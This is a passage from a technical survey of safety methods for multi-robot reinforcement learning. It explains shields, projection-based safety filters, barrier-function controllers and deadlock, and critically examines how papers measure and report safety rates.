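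This restriction is serious because training takes so many steps. Def-MARL used 100,000 updates with 16,384 time steps in each batch for its two simplest navigation tasks. At one batch per update, that is about 1.6 billion steps of 0.03 seconds, or roughly 19 months of continuous operation by one team. On a graphics card, the training took about six hours. Physical robots could not train this way, so the agents have to learn in a simulator, and the safety values they learn are accurate only to the extent that the simulator matches the real machines.

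## Correcting actions before they are carried out

The training methods described so far change what agents learn, so agents that have not yet learned enough can still act unsafely. A safety filter predicts whether each action a policy proposes would break the limit and, if so, changes the action before the machine carries it out. The filter can keep agents safe from the first step of training onward, but only if it can predict what an action will do and find a safe alternative.

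### Shields for actions on a list

When agents choose from a list of actions, researchers usually call the filter a shield. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) adapted shields from single agents to teams. The designer provides a rough model of the environment with a finite number of states, and a rule such as "two robots never occupy the same cell". Before training, a program finds all the states from which the agents can keep to the rule indefinitely. While the agents learn, the shield checks whether each joint action they choose leads to one of those states. If it does, the agents carry it out. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and the agents whose choices it changed receive a penalty.

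For example, suppose two robots stand in neighbouring cells of a row. The left robot chooses to stay and the right robot chooses to move left. The shield changes only the right robot's action, to "stay".

The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and eight have 390,625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they also tested factored shields. Each covers one part of the map, such as a three-by-three block of cells, and checks only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is.

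Both kinds of shield prevented every collision on four maps with two agents. Factored shields also worked with four agents in two navigation tasks. Without a shield, MADDPG had about 207 collisions in one of these tasks and 14,419 in the other over 20,000 training runs. However, the borders slowed agents down, and on all four maps agents with factored shields needed on average 0.3 to 2 more steps than agents with a central shield.

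*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) attributes this delay to a lack of information. Suppose one robot wants to enter a cell that another is leaving for the next block. The first block's shield has no information about whether the next block will admit the departing robot, so it has to allow for that robot staying and stops the one behind. The paper's dynamic shields merge when agents come close, which removes the border, and split again when the agents move apart. Each shield looks only a few steps ahead, so it can be computed while the agents are moving. But if all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a central one, which has to cover about 2.2 billion joint actions for 12 agents with six actions each.

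Dynamic shields prevented all collisions in tests with up to 12 agents when the agents' dynamics were known. Unshielded MADDPG agents that were penalised for collisions averaged 38 collisions in one of the 12-agent tasks. When the shields used a learned model of the agents' motion, the results were weaker. Xiao and colleagues report a safety rate above 90%, which would still allow collisions on almost one step in ten. They also removed the braking action for this test, so the learned model may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

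Both methods depend on finite lists of actions or positions. Xiao and colleagues' agents moved through a continuous space but chose from six actions, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues restricted positions to steps of 0.1. With continuous actions, such a shield has no entry for an arbitrary acceleration and can't try every alternative to find a safe one. Its fallback action, "stay", stops a robot at once on a grid but can fail when the robot has momentum and needs room to brake.

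### Moving to the nearest safe action

With continuous actions, a filter can use geometry instead of a list. If a formula describes the safe region, the filter can calculate the point in that region closest to the proposed action. This is called projection. For a limit of the form g · a ≤ b, where g holds one weight for each component of the action, the nearest safe action to an unsafe proposal p is

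a = p − g × (g · p − b) / (g · g)

In the corridor, g = (1, 1) and b = 1. If the robots propose speeds of 0.8 and 0.6, their combined speed exceeds the limit by 0.4. Since g · g = 2, the filter slows each robot by 0.2, and they drive at 0.6 and 0.4. This calculation requires both proposals. If each robot has its own filter, the result depends on the assumptions built into each filter about the other robot.

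| Rule | Speeds | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint filter finds the nearest safe pair | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | Safe, with the whole limit in use |
| Each robot removes the whole excess | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 | Safe, with 40% of the limit unused |
| Each robot expects the other to yield | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.4 | Unsafe |
| Each robot removes half the excess | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | Same as the joint filter |

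Under the last rule, each robot still needs the other's proposal to calculate the excess, and has to rely on the other robot following the same rule. If only one removes its half of the excess, the total is 1.2.

### A safety layer for MADDPG

The central layer that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues added to MADDPG makes this kind of joint correction. Since the designer may not know how actions affect the limits, the layer learns an approximate formula for each one:

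c(next state) ≈ c(current state) + g(current state) · a

Here c measures how close the agents are to breaking the limit, and g shows how strongly each part of the joint action affects c. Suppose the corridor robots are 2 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If c is the negative of the gap, it starts at −2 and must not exceed −1. Each metre per second of either robot's speed shortens the gap by 1 metre over the next second, so g = (1, 1). The condition −2 + a1 + a2 ≤ −1 then simplifies to the usual a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

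Before training, the agents take random actions from random starting states. A small neural network for each of the six collision limits learns g from the results. The value of g varies from state to state, but in any given state the formula is linear in the joint action. Finding the nearest joint action that meets all six limits is therefore a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that solvers handle efficiently. The formula predicts only one step ahead, so the layer can allow an action that leads to an unrecoverable state.

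Sometimes no action meets every limit. Suppose the two corridor robots are already moving fast and neither can slow below 0.6 in the next second. Their total speed will be at least 1.2, which is above the limit of 1, so the quadratic program has no solution. With "hard" limits, the filter then can't correct the proposed speeds of 0.8 and 0.6, and the robots are 0.4 over the limit.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' "soft" version adds a slack variable ε to each limit, which measures how far the agents may exceed it, and puts a price ρ on it:

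minimise (distance from the proposal)² + ρ × (sum of all ε)

subject to c + g · a ≤ limit + ε and ε ≥ 0 for each limit

In the example, this version slows both robots to 0.6 and accepts a violation of 0.2, the smallest possible.

The penalty weight ρ must be high enough to prevent avoidable violations. If the robots can slow down freely and ρ is only 0.3, the filter slows each by just 0.15 and leaves an avoidable violation of 0.1. With any ρ above 0.4, the soft version gives the same answer as the hard one for these proposals. In general, ρ must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier of the hard problem. Because calculating this multiplier takes time, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set ρ to 1,000 instead.

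### What the soft limits achieved

Under normal conditions, both versions prevented all collisions in training and testing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder by disturbing the agents at random after each step or by starting runs in unsafe states. They trained each method for 8,000 runs with ten random seeds.

| | No filter | Hard limits | Soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in training, with disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
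| Reward in training, with disturbances | −92 | −90 | −87 |
| Collisions in training, with unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Reward in training, with unsafe starts | −94 | −84 | −136 |

The hard limits failed mainly because the quadratic program often had no solution, which happened in 56.7% of runs with disturbances and 20.9% of runs with unsafe starts. The soft limits cut collisions by about 98% in both cases, but there were still 3,899 collisions in 8,000 runs, or about one for every two runs. The rate was similar after training, with 41 collisions in 100 test runs with disturbances.

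With unsafe starts, the soft limits also lowered the reward from −94 to −136. The reward consists of the distance to the target and a penalty for collisions. Since the agents with soft limits collided far less often, they must have spent much more time away from their targets. This suggests that the filter hurt their ability to reach the targets, although Sheebaelhamd and colleagues write that it did not in either setting.

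The design is of limited use for decentralised agents, partly because the safety layer is centralised during testing as well as training. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest penalising agents whenever the layer intervenes, so that their policies might learn to act safely without it, but they leave this to future work.

The other problem is that the published algorithm adds exploration noise after the projection. A corrected action lies on the edge of the safe region, so the noise can easily push it back over the limit. The tests had no collisions under normal conditions, which suggests that the noise did little harm there, perhaps because it was small. Adding the noise before the projection would avoid the problem.

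### A filter on every vehicle

Later methods give each agent its own filter. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) splits each agent's decisions into two levels. A learned policy chooses a skill: cruise, speed up, yield, or change lanes left or right. A quadratic program then calculates the steering and acceleration for that skill at every step. Its constraints, called barrier conditions, limit how fast the vehicle may use up its safety margin from each neighbour and the edge of the road.

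The program has parameters such as the size of the safety zone around the vehicle and how quickly the vehicle may approach the zone's edge. A neural network sets these based on the vehicle's observations. The vehicles share a central critic during training, but each then chooses its own skills and solves its own program.

Each vehicle's filter uses the current velocities of neighbouring vehicles and changes only its own vehicle's action. It therefore resembles the rule that has each corridor robot remove the whole excess. Two vehicles approaching each other may both brake harder than necessary. If a neighbour suddenly speeds up, a vehicle may no longer be able to brake or steer hard enough to meet its conditions.

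Ahmad and colleagues tested HMARL-CBF in a driving simulator with five road layouts and 15 to 40 vehicles. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The best of four other learning methods had success rates between 11% at a tollgate and 85% at a roundabout. HMARL-CBF's rates were between 93% and 99%, and were high from the start of training. The other methods had no safety filter and no model of how a vehicle moves, so the results are strong evidence for using a filter but provide little evidence of how HMARL-CBF compares with other filters. In the bottleneck layout, Ahmad and colleagues also raised the other methods' safety penalties by factors of five and ten, but none of those methods had a success rate above 75%.

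The learned parameters made a large difference. With fixed parameters at the ends of their permitted ranges, the success rate was 52% in the merging layout and zero in the other four. Including a barrier condition in the program is therefore not enough to make a filter useful. The success rate doesn't separate crashes from failures to arrive, so it is unclear which happened.

Ahmad and colleagues' safety theorem states that vehicles which start safely and meet their barrier conditions stay safe. It assumes that some action always meets all the conditions, but there may be no such action within the fixed ranges the program sets for acceleration and steering. It also assumes that the filter's model is accurate, but in the tests the filter used a simplified bicycle model while a physics engine moved the vehicles. With narrower lanes, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90% because some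 vehicles got stuck and others hit the edge of the road, which one of the conditions was supposed to prevent.

### Learning the correction

Solving a quadratic program at every step takes time, so a neural network can learn to imitate the solver. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, first train agents with MAPPO and then freeze their policies. A graph neural network looks at each agent's neighbours and adds a correction to the proposed action:

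action = proposed action + λ × correction

where λ is a fixed strength. The network trains on corrections from a quadratic program and also learns a barrier function. Once trained, it calculates each correction in a single pass, without a solver.

In the test, agents had to cover landmarks without colliding or leaving their area.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
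| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| MAPPO with learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The correction removed about nine-tenths of MAPPO's violations with little loss of performance. The remaining violation rate of 3.3% contradicts Deng and colleagues' statement that their method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints". As with DGPPO, the guarantee doesn't extend to the trained network, which learns the barrier condition only from recorded states. The finished system doesn't check whether the corrected action is safe. The violation rate is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, and this definition doesn't match the figures in the table.

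### Constraint-manifold control

A method called HMM, from June 2026, avoids both a solver and a learned correction. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* describes how it turns each safety limit h ≤ 0 into an equation by adding a slack variable μ:

h + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

If h is −0.3, μ is 0.3. In the MADDPG layer, slack measures how far the agents exceed a limit, but here it measures how far they are below it. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. An agent that stays on this surface is safe, because h cannot be positive while μ is zero or more.

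To stay on the surface, the agent can move only along it. The directions along the surface at a given point make up its tangent space, and HMM projects each proposed action onto that space. HMM also makes the slack μ change more slowly as μ gets smaller. The slack changes at a rate of α(μ) times an artificial control input, and α is zero when μ is zero.

Suppose a robot controls its speed directly and tries to drive straight at a wall. Projecting its action onto the tangent space leaves it a share α² / (1 + α²) of the proposed speed:

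| α | Share of speed towards the wall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

Driving parallel to the wall doesn't use up any slack, so the robot keeps all its speed in that direction. HMM adds one term to compensate for neighbours' movement and another to correct small numerical errors.

The HMM filter is fast because it corrects actions by direct calculation. On the same graphics processor, 200,000 training iterations would take about 9.4 hours with HMM and 136.8 hours with a barrier-function filter that solves a quadratic program at every step. This comparison does not measure how safely the two filters work.

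The limit requires an agent to keep the safe distance, plus a fixed buffer and the braking distance, from each of its three nearest neighbours or obstacles. HMM calculates the braking distance as in the earlier condition for two approaching robots, using the combined braking distance of both agents for another agent and only the agent's own braking distance for an obstacle.

Every eight steps, a learned policy gives each agent a subgoal, a nearby position to move towards. A simple controller turns the subgoal into a proposed action, which this filter then corrects. MAPPO trains the policy using a central critic, and the agents then choose subgoals from local observations. The filter has no learned parts, so it stays the same throughout training, but an agent's teammates still change as they learn.

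In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for the whole run. The safety rate was high from the beginning of training, unlike in DGPPO and other methods that have to learn safety from violations. It also stayed close to 100% in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

### Does the guarantee hold?

HMM is proven to keep agents safe forever if they start safe, but the proof depends on several assumptions that real teams may not meet.

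Each agent must know its own dynamics, and these must be control-affine, meaning that its state s changes at a rate of f(s) + G(s)u, where u is its action and f and G are known functions. Many vehicles and drones meet these conditions if the designer has a good model. Each action must also affect only the agent that takes it, so the theorem does not cover robots that push a package together. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* lists physical contact and moving objects as a limitation.

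HMM relies on neighbouring robots braking too. In the earlier braking example, two robots approaching each other at 1 metre per second each needed a gap of 2.5 metres if both braked and 4.5 metres if only one did. If we ignore the fixed buffer, HMM requires only the smaller gap, so 3 metres would meet its limit but be too little if the other robot didn't react. A faulty robot or a car driven by a person might not react.

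Even a working HMM agent considers only its three nearest neighbours, so in a crowd it may not react to a fourth agent approaching from outside. According to the proof, only one agent in each pair needs to enforce the limit, but the braking distance is calculated on the assumption that both do.

The proof also requires knowing the neighbour's acceleration, because the limit depends on closing speed and so changes at a rate that depends on that acceleration. The theorem assumes only that agents can observe their neighbours' positions and velocities. The neighbour's acceleration is the action it is choosing at that same moment, so this is the same problem as in the corridor. In the braking example, an error of 0.5 metres per second squared in the neighbour's acceleration makes the required gap grow 1 metre per second faster than expected, or 3 centimetres in a step of 0.03 seconds.

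Real actions are bounded, but HMM's formula can return an acceleration that the motors cannot produce. The full single-agent theorem therefore assumes that a feasible action exists. The multi-agent theorem does not list this assumption separately. An agent can also face too many limits at once. A robot that moves in a plane controls two numbers, so it can exactly satisfy at most two active limits. With three, its action can only be a compromise between them. Even two are too many if they push in exactly opposite directions, as when a robot is squeezed between two others.

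The theorem applies to continuous time, but a computer updates actions in steps. Between updates, an agent can drift off the surface and briefly break the limit. The paper lists this as one of four causes of the remaining violations. The others are ignored neighbours, too many active limits and errors in estimating neighbours' states. It doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

### Safe but stuck

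A filter can also keep every agent safe but prevent the team from finishing its task. Suppose the corridor robots have to swap ends. They drive towards each other until the filter stops them. At the next step both propose to drive forward again, and the filter stops them again, so they are deadlocked. One robot would have to back out of the corridor to let the other through, but the filter never makes it do so, because it always makes the smaller change to the proposed action. If a robot proposes a speed of 0.5 forwards, stopping changes the proposal by 0.5, while backing up at 0.3 changes it by 0.8.

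*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists deadlock and the lack of a feasible action among the open problems for filters with hard barrier conditions. Deng and colleagues also warn that their correction could cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

Resolving a deadlock requires changing the proposed action. In HMM, the learned policy can give one robot a subgoal behind it, and the filter allows the robot to reverse. Because waiting in the corridor earns little reward, the policy can learn to set such subgoals during training. The HMM experiments compared agents that drove straight towards their goals without a filter, the same agents with the filter, and the full method. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals.

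| Task | No filter | Filter only | Filter and subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32 / 32 | 98 / 49 | 99.8 / 87 |
| Form a line | 33 / 33 | 97 / 48 | 99.7 / 86 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62 / 60 | 99 / 71 | 99.7 / 72 |
| Reach assigned goals, steering like a bicycle | 61 / 59 | 97 / 55 | 98.6 / 65 |
| Fly drones, simplified dynamics | 74 / 40 | 99.6 / 43 | 99.8 / 94 |
| Fly drones, realistic dynamics | 74 / 74 | 98.6 / 95 | 99.9 / 99 |

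In the bicycle task, the filter made far more agents safe but slightly reduced the share that reached their goals. In the simplified drone task, almost all the agents were safe with the filter alone, but more than half didn't reach their goals. Adding subgoals more than doubled the success rate in that task. The paper reports that agents without subgoals often got stuck or took poor routes, but it doesn't count these cases separately. In the first two tasks, the agents could also decide among themselves which goal each would go to, so some of the improvement may come from better goal assignment.

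HMARL-CBF's skills serve a similar purpose, since a vehicle can choose to yield even when its filter would let it continue. Ahmad and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the learned choice of skills with a random one. Success in the bottleneck fell from 99% to 65%, and average travel time, adjusted for the success rate, almost quadrupled. At the tollgate, success fell only to 91%, but adjusted travel time nearly doubled.

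Planning doesn't resolve every deadlock. When HMM's agents had assigned goals they could not swap, subgoals raised the success rate only from 71% to 72%, even though almost all agents stayed safe. Two robots with the same policy can also both back up, drive forward and meet again, unless a right-of-way rule or random choices make them act differently.

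## Testing whether the system is safe

The meaning of a test result depends on the simulated task and on what the testers chose to count. For example, two robots stuck in a corridor never collide, so they get a perfect score in any test that counts only collisions.

### What the main test beds contain

Many of the results for continuous actions come from four families of simulated tasks.

| Test bed | What one agent controls | What counts as unsafe | What it leaves out |
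|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Some of the joints of a robot body | Coming too close to a wall or moving obstacle; for ant robots, also toppling over | Separate machines that endanger one another |
| Modified particle environments | The acceleration of one disc in a plane | Touching another disc or an obstacle; in one task, losing the connection | Sensor noise, delays and pushing objects |
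| LiDAR navigation | One simulated vehicle or drone | Colliding with an agent or obstacle | Pushing objects, and errors about neighbours' states |
| VMAS | One simple robot in a plane | Breaking any of the limits set for the task | The third dimension and most details of real robots |

The word "agent" is misleading in the MuJoCo tasks because each agent controls only part of one robot. A running cheetah with six joints can be split into two agents with three joints each or six agents with one joint each. Gu and colleagues built a similar task in which 14 agents move a pair of robot arms. They argue that this division suits modular robots, whose parts may lose contact with one another. But an accident to a shared body affects all of its agents, so these tasks test whether several learners can control one machine together.

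A safety cost in MuJoCo is also more like a warning than a crash. In one ant task, the unsafe strips along the two walls take up 40% of a 9-metre corridor, and the cost per step is the same at the edge of a strip as against the wall.

The particle tasks do have separate agents, and they include a realistic difficulty. Each disc has a radius of 0.05 units and a top speed and maximum acceleration of 1. Two discs that meet head-on at full speed need 1 unit to stop, but they detect each other only when their centres are 0.5 apart. If they can only brake, each must already be moving at 0.63 or less. The policies therefore have to learn to slow the discs down before they detect each other.

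The discs know their neighbours' exact positions and velocities, and a run lasts only 128 steps of 0.03 seconds, so an agent that is "safe for the whole run" has been safe for 3.84 seconds. If an agent became unsafe in 1% of runs and continued to do so at that rate, it would become unsafe about nine times an hour. The rate probably falls once agents reach their goals, so failures per trip would be a better measure than failures per hour.

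In the LiDAR tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for DGPPO, agents detect obstacles with a sensor that measures distances with a laser, but get information about nearby agents directly from the simulator. The vehicles in these tasks are more varied than the discs, and the most complex is a drone whose state consists of 12 numbers. VMAS has simpler robots, but some of its tasks require them to move a shared object, so one agent's action can directly affect the others.

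### The same failures under three measures

Suppose two policies each control ten agents for 100 runs. Under policy A, all ten agents collide in one run and stay in contact for 50 steps. Under policy B, one agent touches an obstacle for one step in each of ten runs.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that stay safe for a whole run | 99% | 99% |
| Runs without any violation | 99% | 90% |
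| Unsafe steps per run, added up over all agents | 5 | 0.1 |

The policies tie on the first measure, A does better on the second, and B does better on the third. With a cost budget of 1 per run, B would pass and A would fail.

Papers in this field measure safety in three ways. Gu and colleagues plot the safety cost, which counts unsafe steps. The papers on Def-MARL, DGPPO and HMM report the share of safe agents in their simulated tests. In the test where drones had to keep a moving target in view, Zhang and colleagues instead report the share of runs in which every drone stayed safe. Def-MARL's 100% in that test therefore can't be compared directly with its 97.9% to 99.0% in simulated navigation.

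Success rates have the same problem. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* reports that 87% of HMM's agents stayed safe and reached a goal in the goal-covering task. With three agents per run, the whole team may have succeeded in 62% to 87% of runs, or about 67% if the agents' failures were independent. In the narrow-corridor drone test, a run counted as a success only if the drones covered every goal and all stayed safe.

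None of these measures records how bad a violation was. Two discs that overlap slightly at low speed count the same as two that collide at full speed. A tester can easily record the deepest overlap in each run and the closing speed at first contact to distinguish minor contacts from serious collisions.

### What 99.5% means for 512 agents

Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL with 8 agents and then tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The share of safe agents hardly changed, but the estimated chance that every agent stays safe for a whole run fell a great deal. The last two columns give estimates of this chance, one assuming that agents fail independently and the other that every violation is a separate collision between two agents.

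| Agents | Safe agents | Unsafe agents per run | Clean runs if agents fail independently | Clean runs if all violations are two-agent collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% | 97% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% | 28% |

With 512 agents, a safety rate of 99.5% means about 2.6 unsafe agents per run. If failures were independent, the chance that no agent fails would be 0.995^512, or about 8%.

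Real failures are correlated, because a collision between two agents makes both of them unsafe. The same number of unsafe agents then comes from half as many incidents, so more runs are clean. A traffic jam could involve dozens of agents. At the extreme, all 512 agents would fail in one run out of 200 and none would fail in the rest. The safety rate would still be 99.5%, and 99.5% of runs would be clean. The published average would be the same in all these cases, so testers need to count the clean runs directly.

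Small differences in the safety rate also matter more in a large team. When the 512 agents shared their cost ceilings, the rate rose from 99.5% to 99.9%, which cut the average number of unsafe agents per run from about 2.6 to 0.5. If agents failed independently, the share of runs with no unsafe agents would rise from 8% to about 60%.

The most relevant safety figure depends on how the system is used. A company whose robots make separate deliveries may care mostly about the risk to each robot. If one crash stops the whole warehouse, the share of runs without a crash is more relevant.

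### How much a clean record proves

If a team fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 96 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

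The main tests of Def-MARL and DGPPO used 96 runs per task, with three trained teams each run from 32 starting conditions. With three agents per run, each task's safety rate is based on 288 agents. Def-MARL's 99.0% on one navigation task means three agents were unsafe, and its 97.9% on another means six were, a difference that could come from two collisions.

The 96 runs also provide less evidence than 96 independent runs would, because each group of 32 shares one trained network. If a network has learned to turn the wrong way in some situation, the error can recur in all of its runs. The 96 runs are enough to expose a common fault in these three networks, but they provide little evidence about what a fourth training run would produce. Even if all three networks were perfectly safe, up to 63% of training runs could still produce an unsafe network, because at that rate the chance of three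 safe networks in a row would be 0.37³, or about 5%.

A designer can best judge a training method by training more networks with it. To approve a single network, the designer can test that network from thousands of starting conditions and ignore the others. This takes little computing in a simulator, since 3,000 runs of 3.84 seconds total just over three hours of simulated time.

The final test needs fresh runs if the designer picked the network because it did well in earlier ones. Suppose ten networks each fail in 3% of runs. The chance that at least one of them gets through 96 runs without a failure is about 42%, and the designer would probably pick that one.

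Random starting conditions can also miss the most dangerous situations. If one start in 1,000 leads to a head-on meeting at high speed, 96 random starts have a 9% chance of including one. Testers can set up dangerous situations on purpose by having agents approach each other at full speed from just outside sensor range or all converge on one point. These runs find faults much faster than random starts, but they don't measure how often the team will fail in normal use.

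Physical tests are even smaller. Besides the three-drone runs, Zhang and colleagues flew seven drones through the same corridor from nine starting conditions. All nine runs succeeded, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

### Comparing methods fairly

The tests of Def-MARL and DGPPO used nearly the same settings for the new method on every task, while the competing methods ran at a few fixed settings, such as three penalty weights. The results show that the competing methods are sensitive to their settings. They don't show how well those methods would do after careful tuning for one task, which is what a designer with one task to solve would do. A fairer test would give each method the same number of tuning runs on each task.

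Readers can't always tell from a baseline's label which version of an algorithm was tested. In the papers on Def-MARL and DGPPO, "Lagr(1)" and "Lagr(5)" are versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian whose multiplier starts at 1 or 5 and barely changes. The HMM paper uses the same labels but describes the numbers as learning rates. A learning rate of 5 would be 50 million times the rate in the official code. The description may be a mistake, but it leaves unclear which version the HMM experiments used.

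HMM's filter needs a model of how each vehicle moves, while DGPPO and Def-MARL learn without one. If HMM is safer than DGPPO, the model may explain part of the difference, and a designer without an accurate model can't expect the same result.

Some methods, such as DGPPO, collect more data per update than others. Comparing methods by number of updates is only fair if the testers also test the other methods with the same amount of data.

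Finally, testing only the finished policies misses every violation that occurred during training. Def-MARL's training on its simplest tasks took roughly 1.6 billion steps, equivalent to 12.8 million runs of 128 steps. If only 1% of those runs had contained a violation, 128,000 would have been unsafe. Such runs do no harm in a simulator, but for a team that has to learn on real machines, the total number of violations during training matters at least as much as the final safety rate, and a paper should report both.

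### More agents or less space

Adding agents to a test does not necessarily make it more crowded. In Def-MARL's test with 512 agents, the area grew with the team, so each agent had about as many neighbours as in training. Zhang and colleagues did this to keep the situations similar to those the agents had learned from. The result shows that a policy can work in a much larger team, but not that it can handle more agents in the same space.

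The HMM tests kept the map the same size and raised the number of agents from 3 to as many as 21, which increased the number of pairs that could collide from 3 to up to 210. HMM's agents stayed almost perfectly safe, but the competing methods, including DGPPO, became much less safe as the number of agents grew. These methods had also trained with three agents, so they had learned about collisions in a nearly empty space.

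That test did not include Def-MARL, and HMM has no published result for hundreds of agents at constant density. The two papers therefore don't show which method scales better to more agents.

DGPPO's results with five and seven agents come from policies trained with teams of those sizes, so they don't show that a policy transfers to a larger team. Def-MARL's central training ran out of graphics card memory beyond 16 agents, so on such hardware a larger team has to use a policy trained with fewer agents.

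### Delays, disturbances and real machines

Def-MARL's framework leaves out noise and delays, and DGPPO's leaves out random changes in how the agents move, so good results in their simulators are little evidence of how well either method would handle these conditions.

Even a short delay can use up a safety margin. If two discs detect each other at a distance of 0.5 and can only brake, they can stop in time from speeds of up to 0.63 each when there is no delay. If their observations arrive four steps late, each keeps moving for another 0.12 seconds before it brakes, and the highest safe speed drops to about 0.52. A policy that had learned to approach at 0.6 would be safe in the original test but would collide once the delay was added.

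Testers can find how much delay and noise the system tolerates by delaying observations by one, two and four steps, and by adding noise in gradually increasing amounts. The most useful result is the delay or noise level at which violations start to rise. A designer can compare that level with measurements from the real sensors and radios.

Zhang and colleagues' drone tests included real motors and moving air, but sensing was easy because four base stations in the room supplied the positions. A drone that had to locate its neighbours with its own camera would have worse information. The testers also gave each drone a safety radius larger than the drone itself, and counted a violation when drones entered each other's radius. This is a sensible way to test on hardware because it records failures without breaking drones.

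Errors in observations can also be hard to notice. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that disturbing some agents' observations can raise the team's safety costs with little or no drop in its task reward. Operators should therefore monitor safety directly rather than rely on a drop in reward as a warning.

### Finding the cause of a failure

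The same symptom can have several causes, and some need opposite remedies. The following table lists common symptoms and a first check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier rises steadily | The budget is zero, or no policy can meet the limit | Repeat the training with a small positive budget |
| The agents stand still | The safety penalty outweighs the reward, or a filter blocks every move | Compare the proposed actions with the corrected ones |
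| The average is safe, but rare violations are severe | The limit applies to an average, or discounting hides late violations | Record the worst violation in each run and when it happened |
| The filter often finds no safe action | The agents brake too late, or several limits conflict | Record the speeds and active limits at each failure |
| Safety falls as agents are added | The space is more crowded, the agents overlook some neighbours, or there are simply more agents that can fail | Change the team size and the density separately |
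| Results differ widely between training runs | Training is unstable | Train more networks and plot the reward and cost of each |
| The team is safe in simulation but not on hardware | Delays, noise or an inaccurate model | Add each of these to the simulator until the same failures appear |

If the multiplier levels off with a small positive budget, the zero budget was probably the problem, and a method designed for zero violations may work better. If it still rises, the task may be impossible, for example because some runs start in states from which the agents can't brake in time. A designer can test this by training the agents only to stay safe. If they still keep breaking the limit from certain starting states, adjusting the multiplier won't help.

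When agents stand still, the actions their policy proposes usually show why. If the policy proposes a speed close to zero, it has learned to avoid moving, and a lower penalty or more exploration may help. If it proposes driving forward and the filter stops it, the agents need a way to take turns. Lowering the penalty would make this worse, because the proposed actions would conflict with the filter even more.

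When safety falls in a larger team, the first step is to calculate how much of the fall comes simply from having more agents that can fail. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing in a run, 97% of runs with three agents are free of failures, but only 82% of runs with 20 agents are. If the share of safe agents also falls, the designer can first add agents while keeping density constant, then increase density while keeping the team size constant. A fall only in the second test suggests that the agents can't handle so many neighbours at once. A fall in the first test suggests that distant agents matter more than the policy assumes, as they do when one broken link disconnects the whole network.
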